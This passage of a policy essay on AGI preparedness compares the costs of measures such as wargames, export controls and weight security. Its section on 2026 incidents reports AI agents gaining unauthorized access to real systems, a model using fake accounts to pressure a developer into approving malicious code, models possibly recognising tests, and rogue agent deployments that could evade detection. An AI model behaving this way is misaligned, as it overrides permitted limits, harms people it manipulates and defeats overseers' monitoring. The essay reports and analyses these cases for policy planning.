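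The survey's most quoted risk finding is that 61 percent rated the danger at or above the level they thought acceptable. Only 56 people answered both the question about the level of risk and the one about their acceptable limit. About 25 of them put the risk in a higher range than their own limit, nine put it in the same range, and 22 put it lower. Because the answers were ranges, nobody can tell whether the nine thought the risk exceeded their limit. So 45 percent of the 56, or about a quarter of everyone surveyed, clearly thought the risk was too high. These figures do not support the statement Tkeshelashvili and colleagues make in one passage that most experts believe the risk already exceeds their personal threshold.

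The answers show a problem with acting on warning signs. Respondents were about evenly divided on whether a sign would come, and those who wrote comments knew of no mechanism for making a decision based on one. When asked whether operators could detect a runaway system, intervene and restore safe behavior, 48 percent said it depended entirely on implementation, and 26 percent thought it difficult or impossible.

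Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest deciding which actions should be off-limits whatever the odds. This approach drew far more agreement than any of the probability estimates. Among respondents, 96 percent said that only people should decide to use nuclear weapons, and 89 percent said that AI should not autonomously control the systems that command them. But a ban covers only what people choose to let AI do, so it would not stop a system from acting without authorization.

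### What AI systems did in 2026

Some evidence now exists on small-scale loss of control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment," a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concludes that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but could not have made them highly robust against efforts to find and stop them. METR expected that robustness to increase substantially within months.

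The companies took part voluntarily and could have left at any point without METR telling anyone. METR also admits that it held back some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central, partly to protect its working relationships. The report is therefore more likely to understate the problems than to exaggerate them.

In the summer, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, and other incidents came to light. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The partner told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet.

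These cases are weak evidence about the models' goals, because an obedient model that believed it was in a simulation might have done the same. They are better evidence about how well a developer can detect such incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It found a fourth, from January, only in August, after noticing transcripts the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an automated filter flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

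Another case is harder to blame on a mistaken setup. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The improvement could come from better training or from models detecting that they are being tested.

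How much a passed safety test should reassure an analyst depends on how likely a dangerous model is to pass it. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is dangerously misaligned, and a safe model would pass the test 95 percent of the time. If a dangerous model would pass only 20 percent of the time, a pass lowers the analyst's estimate to about 2 percent. But if a dangerous model can recognize the test and behave well until it ends, it might pass 90 percent of the time, and a pass would lower the estimate only to 9.5 percent.

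### How the camps read the evidence

Anthropic's August report on its models from February to July 2026 raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low." The rating depends on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably catch lesser kinds. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

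Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of METR, reviewed that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agree, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it redacted nothing.

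Skeptics can point out that the reviewers still judged the risk low. The known incidents did limited damage, and those at Anthropic began with a human error that engineers know how to fix. Lindsay's list of "normal" problems, such as overconfidence in automation, describes this kind of failure well.

Concerned analysts can answer that reassurance based on the systems' limited ability will not hold as that ability grows. They can also point out that a single careless contractor does not explain the cases, since Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite separate breakouts involving OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Moonshot. METR's president, Chris Painter, likewise treated the Hugging Face case as part of an industry-wide pattern at a September Senate hearing titled "Rogue AI" (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

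The evidence supports part of each reading. It shows that AI agents can break into outside systems and that a developer may take months to notice, which was still debated two years ago. It does not yet show a model that knew it was acting in the real world and hid from its operators to keep running. An analyst should considerably raise the estimated risk of damaging accidents, and only slightly raise that of a deliberate takeover.

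A July 2026 RAND paper treats AI misbehavior, from small mistakes to physical damage, as "a new baseline feature" of the risks that businesses and governments face, alongside the technology's benefits. Both camps could accept this practical conclusion, since organizations would plan to withstand such failures, as they do for storms or hackers, without first deciding whether AI is likely to end in disaster. Such planning helps less against a system capable enough to defeat the backups, which is the case the concerned camp fears most.

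Fear of an AI catastrophe does not depend on current models behaving badly. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025), a researcher at Anthropic, judged most late-2025 models to be "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about their successors. Analysts who share that view take little comfort from good behavior by weaker systems, so several more years without a catastrophe may hardly change their estimate of the risk, while skeptics will grow more confident.

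## Deciding which preparations are worth their cost

Officials have to write budgets while the two camps still disagree about the danger. Chorev and Predd advise them to plan for the worst because presidents seldom choose their crises, and predict that some steps that look unnecessary today will seem obvious in hindsight. Horowitz and Kahn warn Washington not to "distort U.S. policy by dashing for something that might not exist."

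Both arguments have a gap. After a crisis, people remember the plan that would have helped and forget the plans for crises that never came, so hindsight makes preparation look better than it was. Horowitz and Kahn do not estimate how much AI adoption has been displaced by work on AGI.

The plans that Chorev and Predd want would take some officials' time, while the crash program that Horowitz and Kahn oppose could cost $100 billion or more. "Preparedness" can mean either one, so a planner has to estimate the cost of each measure separately.

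### A rule for comparing measures

A measure pays if

probability of the event × share of the loss avoided × size of the loss > cost + distortion cost

The distortion cost is what a policy loses by diverting money, talent or attention from better uses if AGI does not arrive as feared.

Suppose a crisis would cost $1 trillion and a measure would avoid 1 percent of that loss, or $10 billion. An analyst who puts the chance of the crisis at 1 percent should pay up to $100 million for the measure, including the cost of any distortion it causes. An analyst who puts the chance at 30 percent should pay up to $3 billion. Both should accept the measure at $20 million and reject it at $5 billion, and they should disagree only if it costs between $100 million and $3 billion.

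It is often easier to start with the break-even probability, which is the total cost divided by the loss avoided. At a total cost of $500 million, this measure breaks even at 5 percent. Two analysts who cannot agree on a probability may still both be sure that it is above 5 percent, or that it is below.

The size of the loss matters as much as the probability. American agencies value preventing one death at about $13 million when they judge safety rules, so a disaster that killed ten million people would count as a $130 trillion loss. If an analyst sees a 1 percent chance of that disaster, a measure that removes 1 percent of the risk would be worth up to $13 billion. So two people may disagree about a program because one has a cyberattack in mind and the other a pandemic.

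The number in the formula with the least evidence behind it is usually the share of the loss that a measure would avoid, because nobody has seen an AGI crisis with or without the measure in place. RAND's exercises show what officials ask for in an imagined crisis, which is useful but is not evidence that those measures would work. The shares for different measures also cannot simply be added together, since two measures that would stop the same theft avoid that loss only once.

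### Seven measures, from cheap to expensive

The table applies the rule to the measures that come up most often in the debate. All the figures are invented. The last two columns give the break-even probability for losses of $1 trillion and $20 trillion.

| Measure | Cost | Distortion cost | Share of loss avoided | Pays above ($1 trillion) | Pays above ($20 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency plans and exercises | $20 million | $5 million | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% |
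| Monitoring and warning | $50 million | $10 million | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.06% |
| Independent government testing | $200 million | $50 million | 1% | 2.5% | 0.13% |
| Securing model weights | $2 billion | $1 billion | 3% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Export controls | $5 billion | $10 billion | 5% | 30% | 1.5% |
| A "Manhattan Project" for AGI | $100 billion | $100 billion | 10% | Never | 10% |
| Slowing development by six months | Small | $250 billion | 10% | Never | 12.5% |

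Readers can substitute their own numbers, but only a very large change would move the top three rows below the bottom two. A skeptic who sees even a few percent chance of a serious AI crisis should accept the cheap measures, and a concerned analyst should want strong evidence before accepting the expensive ones.

The Manhattan Project row applies only if the project would reduce the loss. Many concerned analysts think it would make war or an accident more likely. For them, the share of the loss avoided is negative, so no probability of AGI would justify the project. Sprinters have a similar forecast but support the project because the loss they want to avoid is losing to China.

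The costs of some preparations are known. In 2024 Congress gave the new U.S. AI Safety Institute up to $10 million. Britain had started its equivalent the year before with £100 million. One visible cost of export controls is the $4.5 billion charge Nvidia took in 2025 after Washington restricted sales of its H20 chip to China. That figure covers only one company's loss on one chip and leaves out whatever Chinese chipmakers gained from the customers Nvidia lost.

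The original Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money. Panelists at the Federation of American Scientists forum thought a similar state-led effort for AI would be infeasible and possibly counterproductive. They noted that the wartime project depended on secrecy, central control and a government that dominated the field, whereas AI research is global, fairly open and mostly private.

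When the U.S.-China Commission recommended such a program in 2024, it wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies as well as a laboratory. It also wanted a "DX" rating for the goods those companies need. DX is the highest priority in the system that decides which defense orders suppliers must fill first, and the Pentagon gives it to only a few programs. Besides the money it required, the program could therefore have put AI projects ahead of weapons in the queue for scarce parts.

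### What has become law

Most of the preparations Congress has enacted cost little. In December 2025 it added a version of the AGI steering committee from Senator Rounds's bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), to the annual defense policy law, under the milder name Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), the law required the committee to be created by April 1, 2026, to meet quarterly, and to report to Congress by January 31, 2027.

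AGI stayed in the committee's duties. Its members must analyze technologies that might lead to it, from frontier models and agents to new chip designs, as DefenseScoop (2025) reported before the law passed. But Congress did not define AGI, according to an analysis in Lawfare.

| Measure | In law | Proposed or voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency planning | Steering committee to analyze AI risks | Pentagon wargames and response plans |
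| Monitoring and warning | Steering committee to assess AI trends and adversaries' progress | Pentagon program to track AI incidents; reports from large AI contractors |
| Independent testing | Pentagon team to write standards for assessing AI models; isolated "sandboxes" for trying them out | Outside audits that AI companies commission |
| Securing weights | NSA guidance against theft and sabotage | Pentagon strategy to protect weights and key research insights |
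| Export controls | Chip restrictions since October 2022 | Changes to the control lists |
| Manhattan Project | None | The commission's recommendation; a study of a Pentagon-led project |
| Slowing development | None | Calls for a moratorium or a ban |

The testing provisions are in Sections 1533 and 1534 of the same law, which the Congressional Research Service summarizes in *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the law and say many aim to speed up adoption. Congress therefore pursued adoption and AGI planning together, which counts a little against the fear that one must take resources from the other. This evidence would be stronger if the two came with comparable budgets.

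Quarterly meetings and one report to Congress probably cost no more than a few million dollars, mostly in officials' time, but people who understand the subject are scarce. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office assigned in 2022 to oversee the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026. Ten posts at $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year, so a shortage of money probably doesn't explain the vacancies.

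Horowitz and Kahn's complaint is strongest when applied to experts' time. AGI planning costs too little to take much money from AI adoption, but an expert who spends a year on AGI scenarios is not vetting a logistics program. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Pat Harrigan offered in June to the next defense bill, would increase demand for these experts. It would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" at the Pentagon, require at least half its technical staff to have graduate-level or equivalent AI expertise, and send them to work at AI companies for at least 90 days at a time. It would also require the Pentagon to define tiers of AGI by capability, which would fill the gap in the current law.

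Two other proposals would improve warning. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the bill includes a program to report, track and fix AI incidents at the Pentagon. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October bill that would have the defense secretary write reporting requirements for large AI contractors.

The White House has relied on promises from AI companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the terms that six companies accepted on September 29. Each should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor and give a board committee oversight of all three. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new legal requirements. It costs the government almost nothing, but the auditors' findings go to each company's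 own board, so officials might learn of a danger only if the company chose to tell them.

### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

The rule is for judging one measure against one danger. In a 2026 essay republished by Kritik Bakis, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman offer a way to judge a measure against several possible futures. They ask three questions. Will AI reach superintelligence, or remain "bounded and jagged," meaning impressive at some tasks, weak at others and limited for a long time? Will breakthroughs be hard or easy to copy? Is China racing for the frontier? Each question has two possible answers, which gives eight possible worlds.

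| World | Superintelligence | Copying | China racing | What they would stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Yes | Possibly a "Manhattan Project 2.0"; the tightest enforceable export controls; guarded weights; perhaps mutual restraint |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | No | Protecting a secure lead, and slowing down if safety needs time |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Yes | Cyber, biological and infrastructure defenses, while keeping up at the frontier |
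| 4 | Yes | Easy | No | Using a short lead to build defenses and safeguards |
| 5 | No | Hard | Yes | Steady research, fast adoption, export controls and model security |
| 6 | No | Hard | No | Safety, accountability and widely shared gains |
| 7 | No | Easy | Yes | Spreading American systems abroad, perhaps by releasing safe versions openly |
| 8 | No | Easy | No | Spreading trusted systems abroad, as in the contest over 5G |

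A Manhattan Project for AGI is an option only in World 1. In World 2 the United States would not need one, and in World 3 rivals would soon copy whatever a single national champion built. Export controls matter most in World 1, but they also help in World 5 and may delay rivals in World 3. In World 7 they could backfire by hampering the spread of American technology that China would replicate anyway. Guarding model weights is most useful in the four worlds where copying is hard. It helps less in the others, although theft is one reason copying might be easy, so better security could itself make copying harder.

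Sullivan and Feldman think some priorities hold in most of the worlds: computing power, robotics and manufacturing, basic research, skilled people, energy, risk management and work with allies. A planner could add government testing and emergency plans, since every world contains capable AI that someone could misuse.

The worlds are not equally likely, so counting them is only a first step. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of superintelligence at 50 percent, of copying being hard at 30 percent and of China racing at 40 percent. If the three are independent, World 1 has a probability of 6 percent. Another analyst who puts them at 80, 70 and 80 percent gets 45 percent. The second analyst has a serious reason to consider a Manhattan Project, while the first has very little. In practice the three are probably not independent, since Beijing would be more likely to race if it expected superintelligence.

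Sullivan and Feldman would choose the likeliest world as a base case, then look for policies that also work in other worlds or that a government can reverse. They would still prepare for the most dangerous worlds, such as World 1, even if those seem unlikely. They want governments to have a plan ready for each world and intelligence agencies to watch for movement along the three axes, for example by tracking how quickly rivals reproduce new capabilities.

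How easily a preparation can be reversed deserves more attention than it usually gets. A wargame leaves nothing to undo. Officials can loosen an export control in a week, but Chinese factories built in response to it will keep running. A national AGI project would be hard to end because its staff, contractors and members of Congress would have reasons to keep it going after its rationale had faded.

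The scheme leaves out how fast American institutions adopt AI, which Horowitz and Kahn care about most. It also has no axis for whether superintelligence would be safe, though Sullivan and Feldman say a later version might need one. A planner who fears loss of control could find World 2, where the United States has a comfortable lead, more dangerous than World 5.

### Rideout and the no-regrets list

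Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy extends Sullivan and Feldman's search for robust policies. The strategy aims to help the United States avoid strategic disaster on the way to AGI, however AGI develops, and keep as many options as possible for afterward, rather than to win the race or slow it down. It draws on developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Washington would make the AI industry harder to disrupt and build ways to counter an enemy's fast-changing AI weapons. A rival would then gain less by attacking, and American leaders would have less reason to panic at a foreign breakthrough.

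Rideout suits a reader who doesn't know which future to expect, but backup power, dispersed data centers and defenses against weapons that nobody has built yet could cost billions. The break-even probability for those parts would be far higher than for a wargame.

Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience to AI accidents can be a competitive advantage, and that even a modest edge in it could compound over time. If he is right, part of the spending on preparations would pay for itself in ordinary business. He bases the argument on scenarios he constructed, not on measured results.

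Participants in the Federation of American Scientists forum instead looked for no-regrets measures, which are worth taking whether or not AGI comes soon. The test is whether a measure would still be worth taking if the probability of AGI were zero. The organizers turned the discussion into six policy options.

| Option | Worth it if AGI never comes? |
|---|---|
| Define advanced AI by capability, with observable signposts | Hardly, but it costs very little |
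| Build government capacity to test AI | Yes, because agencies need it to adopt any AI safely |
| Run wargames and write contingency plans | Partly; plans for AI-enabled cyberattacks would be useful anyway |
| Set up secure information-sharing with AI companies | Yes, for incidents and software flaws |
| Create a coordination hub modeled on the National Counterterrorism Center | Doubtful; it would need scarce experts and could duplicate existing offices |
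| Coordinate with allies, especially those in the chip supply chain | Yes, because chips matter without AGI |

By this stricter test, three of the six measures are clearly no-regrets, and the first and third are low-regret. The hub's supporters want it to combine intelligence and planning across agencies without controlling AI development, and they may be right that the present arrangement is too fragmented. But the hub is a bet, because its value depends on serious AI crises occurring often enough to justify a standing staff.

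The case for emergency plans is firmer. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), officials playing out an AI crisis most wanted rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, tougher critical infrastructure and a detailed response plan written beforehand. Governments cannot improvise any of these once the crisis has begun. Canada has tried a cheaper version. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a one-day exercise that the think tank held in spring 2025 with the office that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. The report urges governments to assess the hardest scenarios immediately, though it calls its findings preliminary.

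### A hedge that paid off for another reason

Post-quantum cryptography is an example of a good hedge. No existing quantum computer is large enough to break today's encryption, but the U.S. standards agency, NIST, asked cryptographers for replacements in 2016. It published the first three finished standards in August 2024. In July 2024, the White House told Congress that moving the government's priority systems to the new encryption would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, not counting national security systems.

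The designers of the new cryptographic standards were preparing for a quantum computer. In December 2026, it turned out that the weaknesses AI models found in current cryptography do not affect the new standards, so agencies that had begun to migrate were already partly protected.

A planner who counted only the quantum threat would have undervalued the program. Suppose encryption failure would cost $1 trillion and migration would avoid a fifth of that. With a 3 percent chance of a quantum attack by 2035, migration is worth $6 billion, less than its cost of $7.1 billion. If other causes, such as an unexpected mathematical discovery, add one percentage point to the chance of failure, migration is worth $8 billion, more than its cost. Hospital backups, stockpiles of protective equipment and spare transformers also guard against a type of damage whatever its cause, so estimates of their value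 should include all the possible causes.

The example also makes hedging look better than it is. People remember this hedge because it succeeded, but the budgets of the 1950s and 1960s contain plenty that never did. Luck also played a part, since the flaws could have been in the newer mathematics, leaving anyone who switched early worse off. The program's reliable benefits were an inventory of where agencies use encryption and practice in replacing it, both of which would have helped whichever algorithms had failed.

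Standards took eight years, and migration will take most of another decade. An agency that had waited for a warning sign would have started when the NSA issued its alert. Among cheap measures, officials should therefore start those with long lead times before those they can complete in a month.

### What preparation can damage

Distortion costs grow with the size of a measure, and the biggest ones do not appear in any budget.

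**Secrecy.** *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the administration was developing secret safety measures with AI companies, while lawmakers attacked its strategy as "ad-hoc." Some secrecy is sensible, as with methods for attacking encryption. But outsiders cannot check a safeguard they don't know about, and a weak one may stay in use for years. Harrigan's amendment would have the Pentagon consider borrowing from the rules for Restricted Data, the category that covers nuclear weapons design. Information in that category is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private laboratory. Applied to AI, such rules could cover university researchers and the independent testers who find many of the flaws. They would also slow adoption, since classification rules already keep military databases separate.

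**Concentrated power.** A central AGI project would place the most capable AI under one chain of command. The amendment lists what a study of such a project should examine, including its location, staff, security and chain of command. The list omits oversight by the courts or Congress, although the Pentagon would have to report to Congress each year on the wider initiative. Leaving AGI to private companies also concentrates power, but in a few executives who have promised to police themselves. Sullivan and Feldman point out that several competing laboratories might work faster than one, and that even allies would be uneasy if a single country held superintelligence. A skeptic might add that even if the project failed to produce AGI, the government would still employ most of the country's best AI talent.

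**Provoked rivals.** A government can cause a race by preparing for one. Suppose the first analyst in the earlier example thinks announcing a Manhattan Project would raise the chance that China races, from 40 to 70 percent. The probability of World 1 then rises from 6 to 10.5 percent. Anyone who reviewed the project a year later would find the argument for it stronger than before, though the project itself had created much of the danger.

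Beliefs about first-mover advantage make this more likely. In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, the more participants thought the first country to reach AGI would gain, the more seriously they considered steps that could destabilize relations with China. They also wanted a way to assess quickly whether a Chinese AGI would bring a durable advantage. Building that ability is a monitoring measure that might prevent a very serious mistake. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threatening preventive attack. Restraint by agreement requires a willing rival, but a country can build resilience alone without threatening anyone.

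**Neglected conventional forces.** The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion. It notes that military operations in 2026 exposed slow procurement, limited industrial capacity and the "insufficient depth of U.S. munitions stocks." The committee added about $92 billion for munitions, drones, air defense, shipbuilding and other needs to the president's discretionary request. A $100 billion AGI project would cost more than that addition, while an AGI steering committee would cost less than a thousandth of it.

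The danger to conventional forces therefore comes almost entirely from the measures at the bottom of the list. It also depends on how those measures are funded. Even if Congress paid for an AGI project with new borrowing and left munitions funding alone, the DX rating could still delay missiles that needed the same electronics. The Senate committee wrote that its priorities need steady, predictable increases and that "one-time infusions of cash alone" will not achieve them. To judge whether an AGI proposal would hurt the rest of the force, a staffer should ask its sponsor which budget line would pay for it in the third year and which suppliers it would share with the missile programs.

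## Checking which events from 2023 to 2026 changed analysts' minds

The cost of a wargame or an export control changes little from year to year, but the probability estimate used to justify it can change quickly. Planners therefore need to know whether an event gave analysts reason to revise their estimates or they merely cited it to support what they already believed.

To separate the two cases, it helps to check what the analyst wrote about the crux before the event, what their view should have led them to expect, what they wrote afterward, and whether their job or funding changed in between. An analyst who expected the event has little reason to change their mind. One who should have been surprised but calls the event a confirmation deserves closer scrutiny.

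Few analysts wrote down their expectations beforehand, so the table reconstructs them from each camp's arguments.

| Event | Crux | The concerned should have expected | Skeptics should have expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (November 2022) and the extinction statement (May 2023) | Whether AGI is near and catastrophe plausible | More jumps in ability, and growing alarm among experts | A striking product, then slower progress |
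| "Situational Awareness" (June 2024) | Timing, and whether being first is decisive | Nothing, since an essay is an argument and not an outcome | Nothing, for the same reason |
| DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025) | How fast rivals copy | A long Chinese lag, if they believed in a lasting lead | A Chinese equivalent within months |
| Buchanan's interview (March 2025) | Timing | Former officials saying AGI is close | The same, from officials who had built policy on it |
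| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Timing | A large jump | A modest improvement |
| Mythos (April 2026) | Whether effects wait for adoption | A sudden, dangerous capability | A capability that takes years to matter |
| The July 2026 incident | Loss of control | AI acting outside its limits | An ordinary engineering failure |
| Mathematics and cryptography (autumn 2026) | How far the capability trend reaches | Original discoveries | Gains where a computer can check the answer |

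### ChatGPT, the extinction statement and "Situational Awareness"

The Biden administration made its most important AI decision, imposing chip controls on China, in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT cannot explain it. Transformer traces the work behind the controls to a few people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including Ben Buchanan, Jason Matheny and Tarun Chhabra. It also reports that key members of the administration grew more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT appeared. The release therefore probably changed some officials' minds, though Transformer does not name them.

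In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement expressed the signers' beliefs but contained no new evidence. That September the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, published a skeptical essay on the alarm. It warned leaders against extrapolating a recent trend, because the history of machine learning is "littered with short-lived trends," and cited Altman's remark that OpenAI might not begin training its next model for some time. Three years later the trend has not broken, which weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, since the essay claimed only that the trend might break.

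By spring 2026 the Carnegie scholars Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar were writing that AI itself was winning the U.S.-China race and that "we're nowhere near ready for what it will bring." A think tank's tone can change because different people write for it, so a change in tone at Carnegie is weak evidence that anyone there changed their mind.

Some people also became less worried because of the alarm in 2023. For example, some concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study lowered their estimates after seeing the reaction to GPT-4.

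Aschenbrenner's essay brought ideas already in circulation to a wider audience. According to Transformer, "short timelines," "fast takeoffs" and "decisive strategic advantage" had become popular in Washington policy circles after ChatGPT. The U.S.-China Commission called for its Manhattan Project five months after the essay came out, but the timing does not show that the essay persuaded the commissioners. It is hard to find analysts who say in print that the essay changed their minds. It is easier to find opponents, such as Kannegieter, who answered within two months, and Lindsay, who was still using the essay as an example of AGI prophecy in November 2025.

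### DeepSeek and Buchanan's interview

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, the day Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that R1 showed the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke the order. Amodei argued that R1 made chip controls more important.

Sacks used the event to argue against Biden's order, but it is weak evidence on that question. A strong Chinese model shows that Chinese engineers are good and that methods spread, not how much the order had hurt American companies. The event is more relevant to the dispute over copying, and it should have made anyone who expected an American lead to last for years less confident.

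*The twilight of tech unilateralism*, from the political scientist Henry Farrell's newsletter Programmable Mutter, identifies a "New Washington Consensus" built on four claims: competition with China is everything, AGI is right around the corner, whoever gets there first will probably win, and America's main advantage is its control of the chips. DeepSeek's R1 arrived four months after the OpenAI model it resembled, which counts against the third claim and partly against the fourth.

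In July 2025 Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, called the picture of a sprint to AGI "dangerously incomplete." They counted five races, including separate races to integrate AI into national security organizations and into the economy. Kahl later argued in Foreign Affairs that the most significant American advantage was in computing power, not models. The two articles are consistent, so they show that Kahl held a settled view after DeepSeek rather than changing his mind. Horowitz and Kahn also fitted DeepSeek into their argument that the race is a marathon, describing it as one of the Chinese firms that were increasingly keeping pace.

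Buchanan had been Biden's special adviser on AI. In March 2025 he told the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein that he expected extraordinarily capable systems within a few years, quite likely during Trump's term, though he disliked the label AGI. He had left office weeks earlier and no longer had a budget to defend. The interview is evidence of what an important official believed, but not much evidence that he was right. Webster's reporting for WIRED, which Farrell quotes, suggests that the belief predated the interview. Several people who had served under Biden told Webster that some key officials behind the chip controls thought AGI or a self-improving system could arrive soon.

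Around New Year 2026, in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan explained how America could win at the AI frontier and still lose a war if the Pentagon failed to integrate the technology. Horowitz shares this concern. Buchanan's remarks are compatible with expecting AGI soon and do not retract what he told Klein earlier.

### GPT-5 and Eric Schmidt's change of position

Many people found GPT-5 disappointing when OpenAI released it in August 2025, and skeptics took this as a sign of ordinary progress. But METR found that between the releases of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February and GPT-5, the length of task that models could complete had been doubling in under four months, faster than before 2024.

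How much a disappointing release should lower an analyst's forecast depends on how likely they thought a great leap was and how much one would have raised their forecast. Suppose that before GPT-5 came out, an analyst put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 40 percent, saw a one-in-four chance that GPT-5 would be a great leap, and would have gone up to 50 percent if it was. An ordinary GPT-5 should then lower their estimate to about 37 percent. An analyst who drops to 10 percent is either overreacting or had based their forecast on one product far more than they acknowledged in their earlier writing.

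Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar complaint about their own new supporters. Interest in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, surged after GPT-5's release. In their newsletter of the same name, they called this "strange" and asked how reliable people's evidence could be if one product update changed their view of AI's whole trajectory. They wrote that readers who came to the thesis through disappointment with GPT-5 may not have understood it. The essay counts even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so its argument never depended on AI models being weak.

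Schmidt, the former chair of the National Security Commission on AI, changed his position more clearly than any other prominent figure. In March 2025 he co-wrote the strategy paper that proposed MAIM. In the Wall Street Journal that year he wrote that systems matching the world's top scientists were arriving soon, "likely by the end of the decade." In August he and Selina Xu wrote in the New York Times that it was uncertain how soon AGI could be achieved and that science had "yet to find a clear path" to machines that surpass people. They feared that a country fixated on AGI would fall behind China, which was concentrating on using existing AI.

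| Crux | Schmidt earlier in 2025 | Schmidt in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When AGI will come | Probably by 2030 | Uncertain, with no clear path yet |
| What decides the contest with China | The paper on MAIM assumes that superintelligence could be decisive | Using today's AI widely, alongside the frontier |

In the passages Farrell quotes from the op-ed, Schmidt and Xu's reasons for the change are public alienation, missed uses of existing tools and China's different priorities. GPT-5 revealed none of these, so the reasons fit a longer reconsideration, although the model could have triggered the op-ed, which followed it by less than two weeks. Farrell, who did not believe AGI was close, read the change as a sign that the bets behind American strategy were failing. Schmidt does not appear to have published another revision of his views since, although AI capabilities have been improving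 faster.

### Mythos

Mythos should have troubled anyone who thought that capabilities always take years to matter, and its announcement prompted statements from people who had not previously sounded like the concerned camp. In May, *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahmood 2026), written for the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, said that releases of AI models "are now national security events." *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough* (Ball 2026), published the same month, argued that AI posed immediate risks to national security and that Washington lacked urgency. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, wrote it with a co-author from the other party. They noted that they had served very different presidents, so party loyalty is a poor explanation for their agreement.

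People already in the concerned camp saw Mythos as part of a continuing trend. Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, called it "one signal in a broader trajectory" and expected risks beyond cybersecurity, including biological ones. In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, Buchanan recalled concluding in 2019 and 2020 that AI could, in theory, help at every step of a hacking operation, and he said Mythos made that conclusion far more robust. It is fair to call this confirmation, because he had written down a specific prediction years earlier. He also still believed that cyber operations are better for quietly collecting information and shaping events than for sending threats, a view that Mythos might have shaken. ChinaTalk disclosed that he advises Anthropic, the company that built the model, so his praise for its abilities warrants more skepticism than his predictions from 2019.

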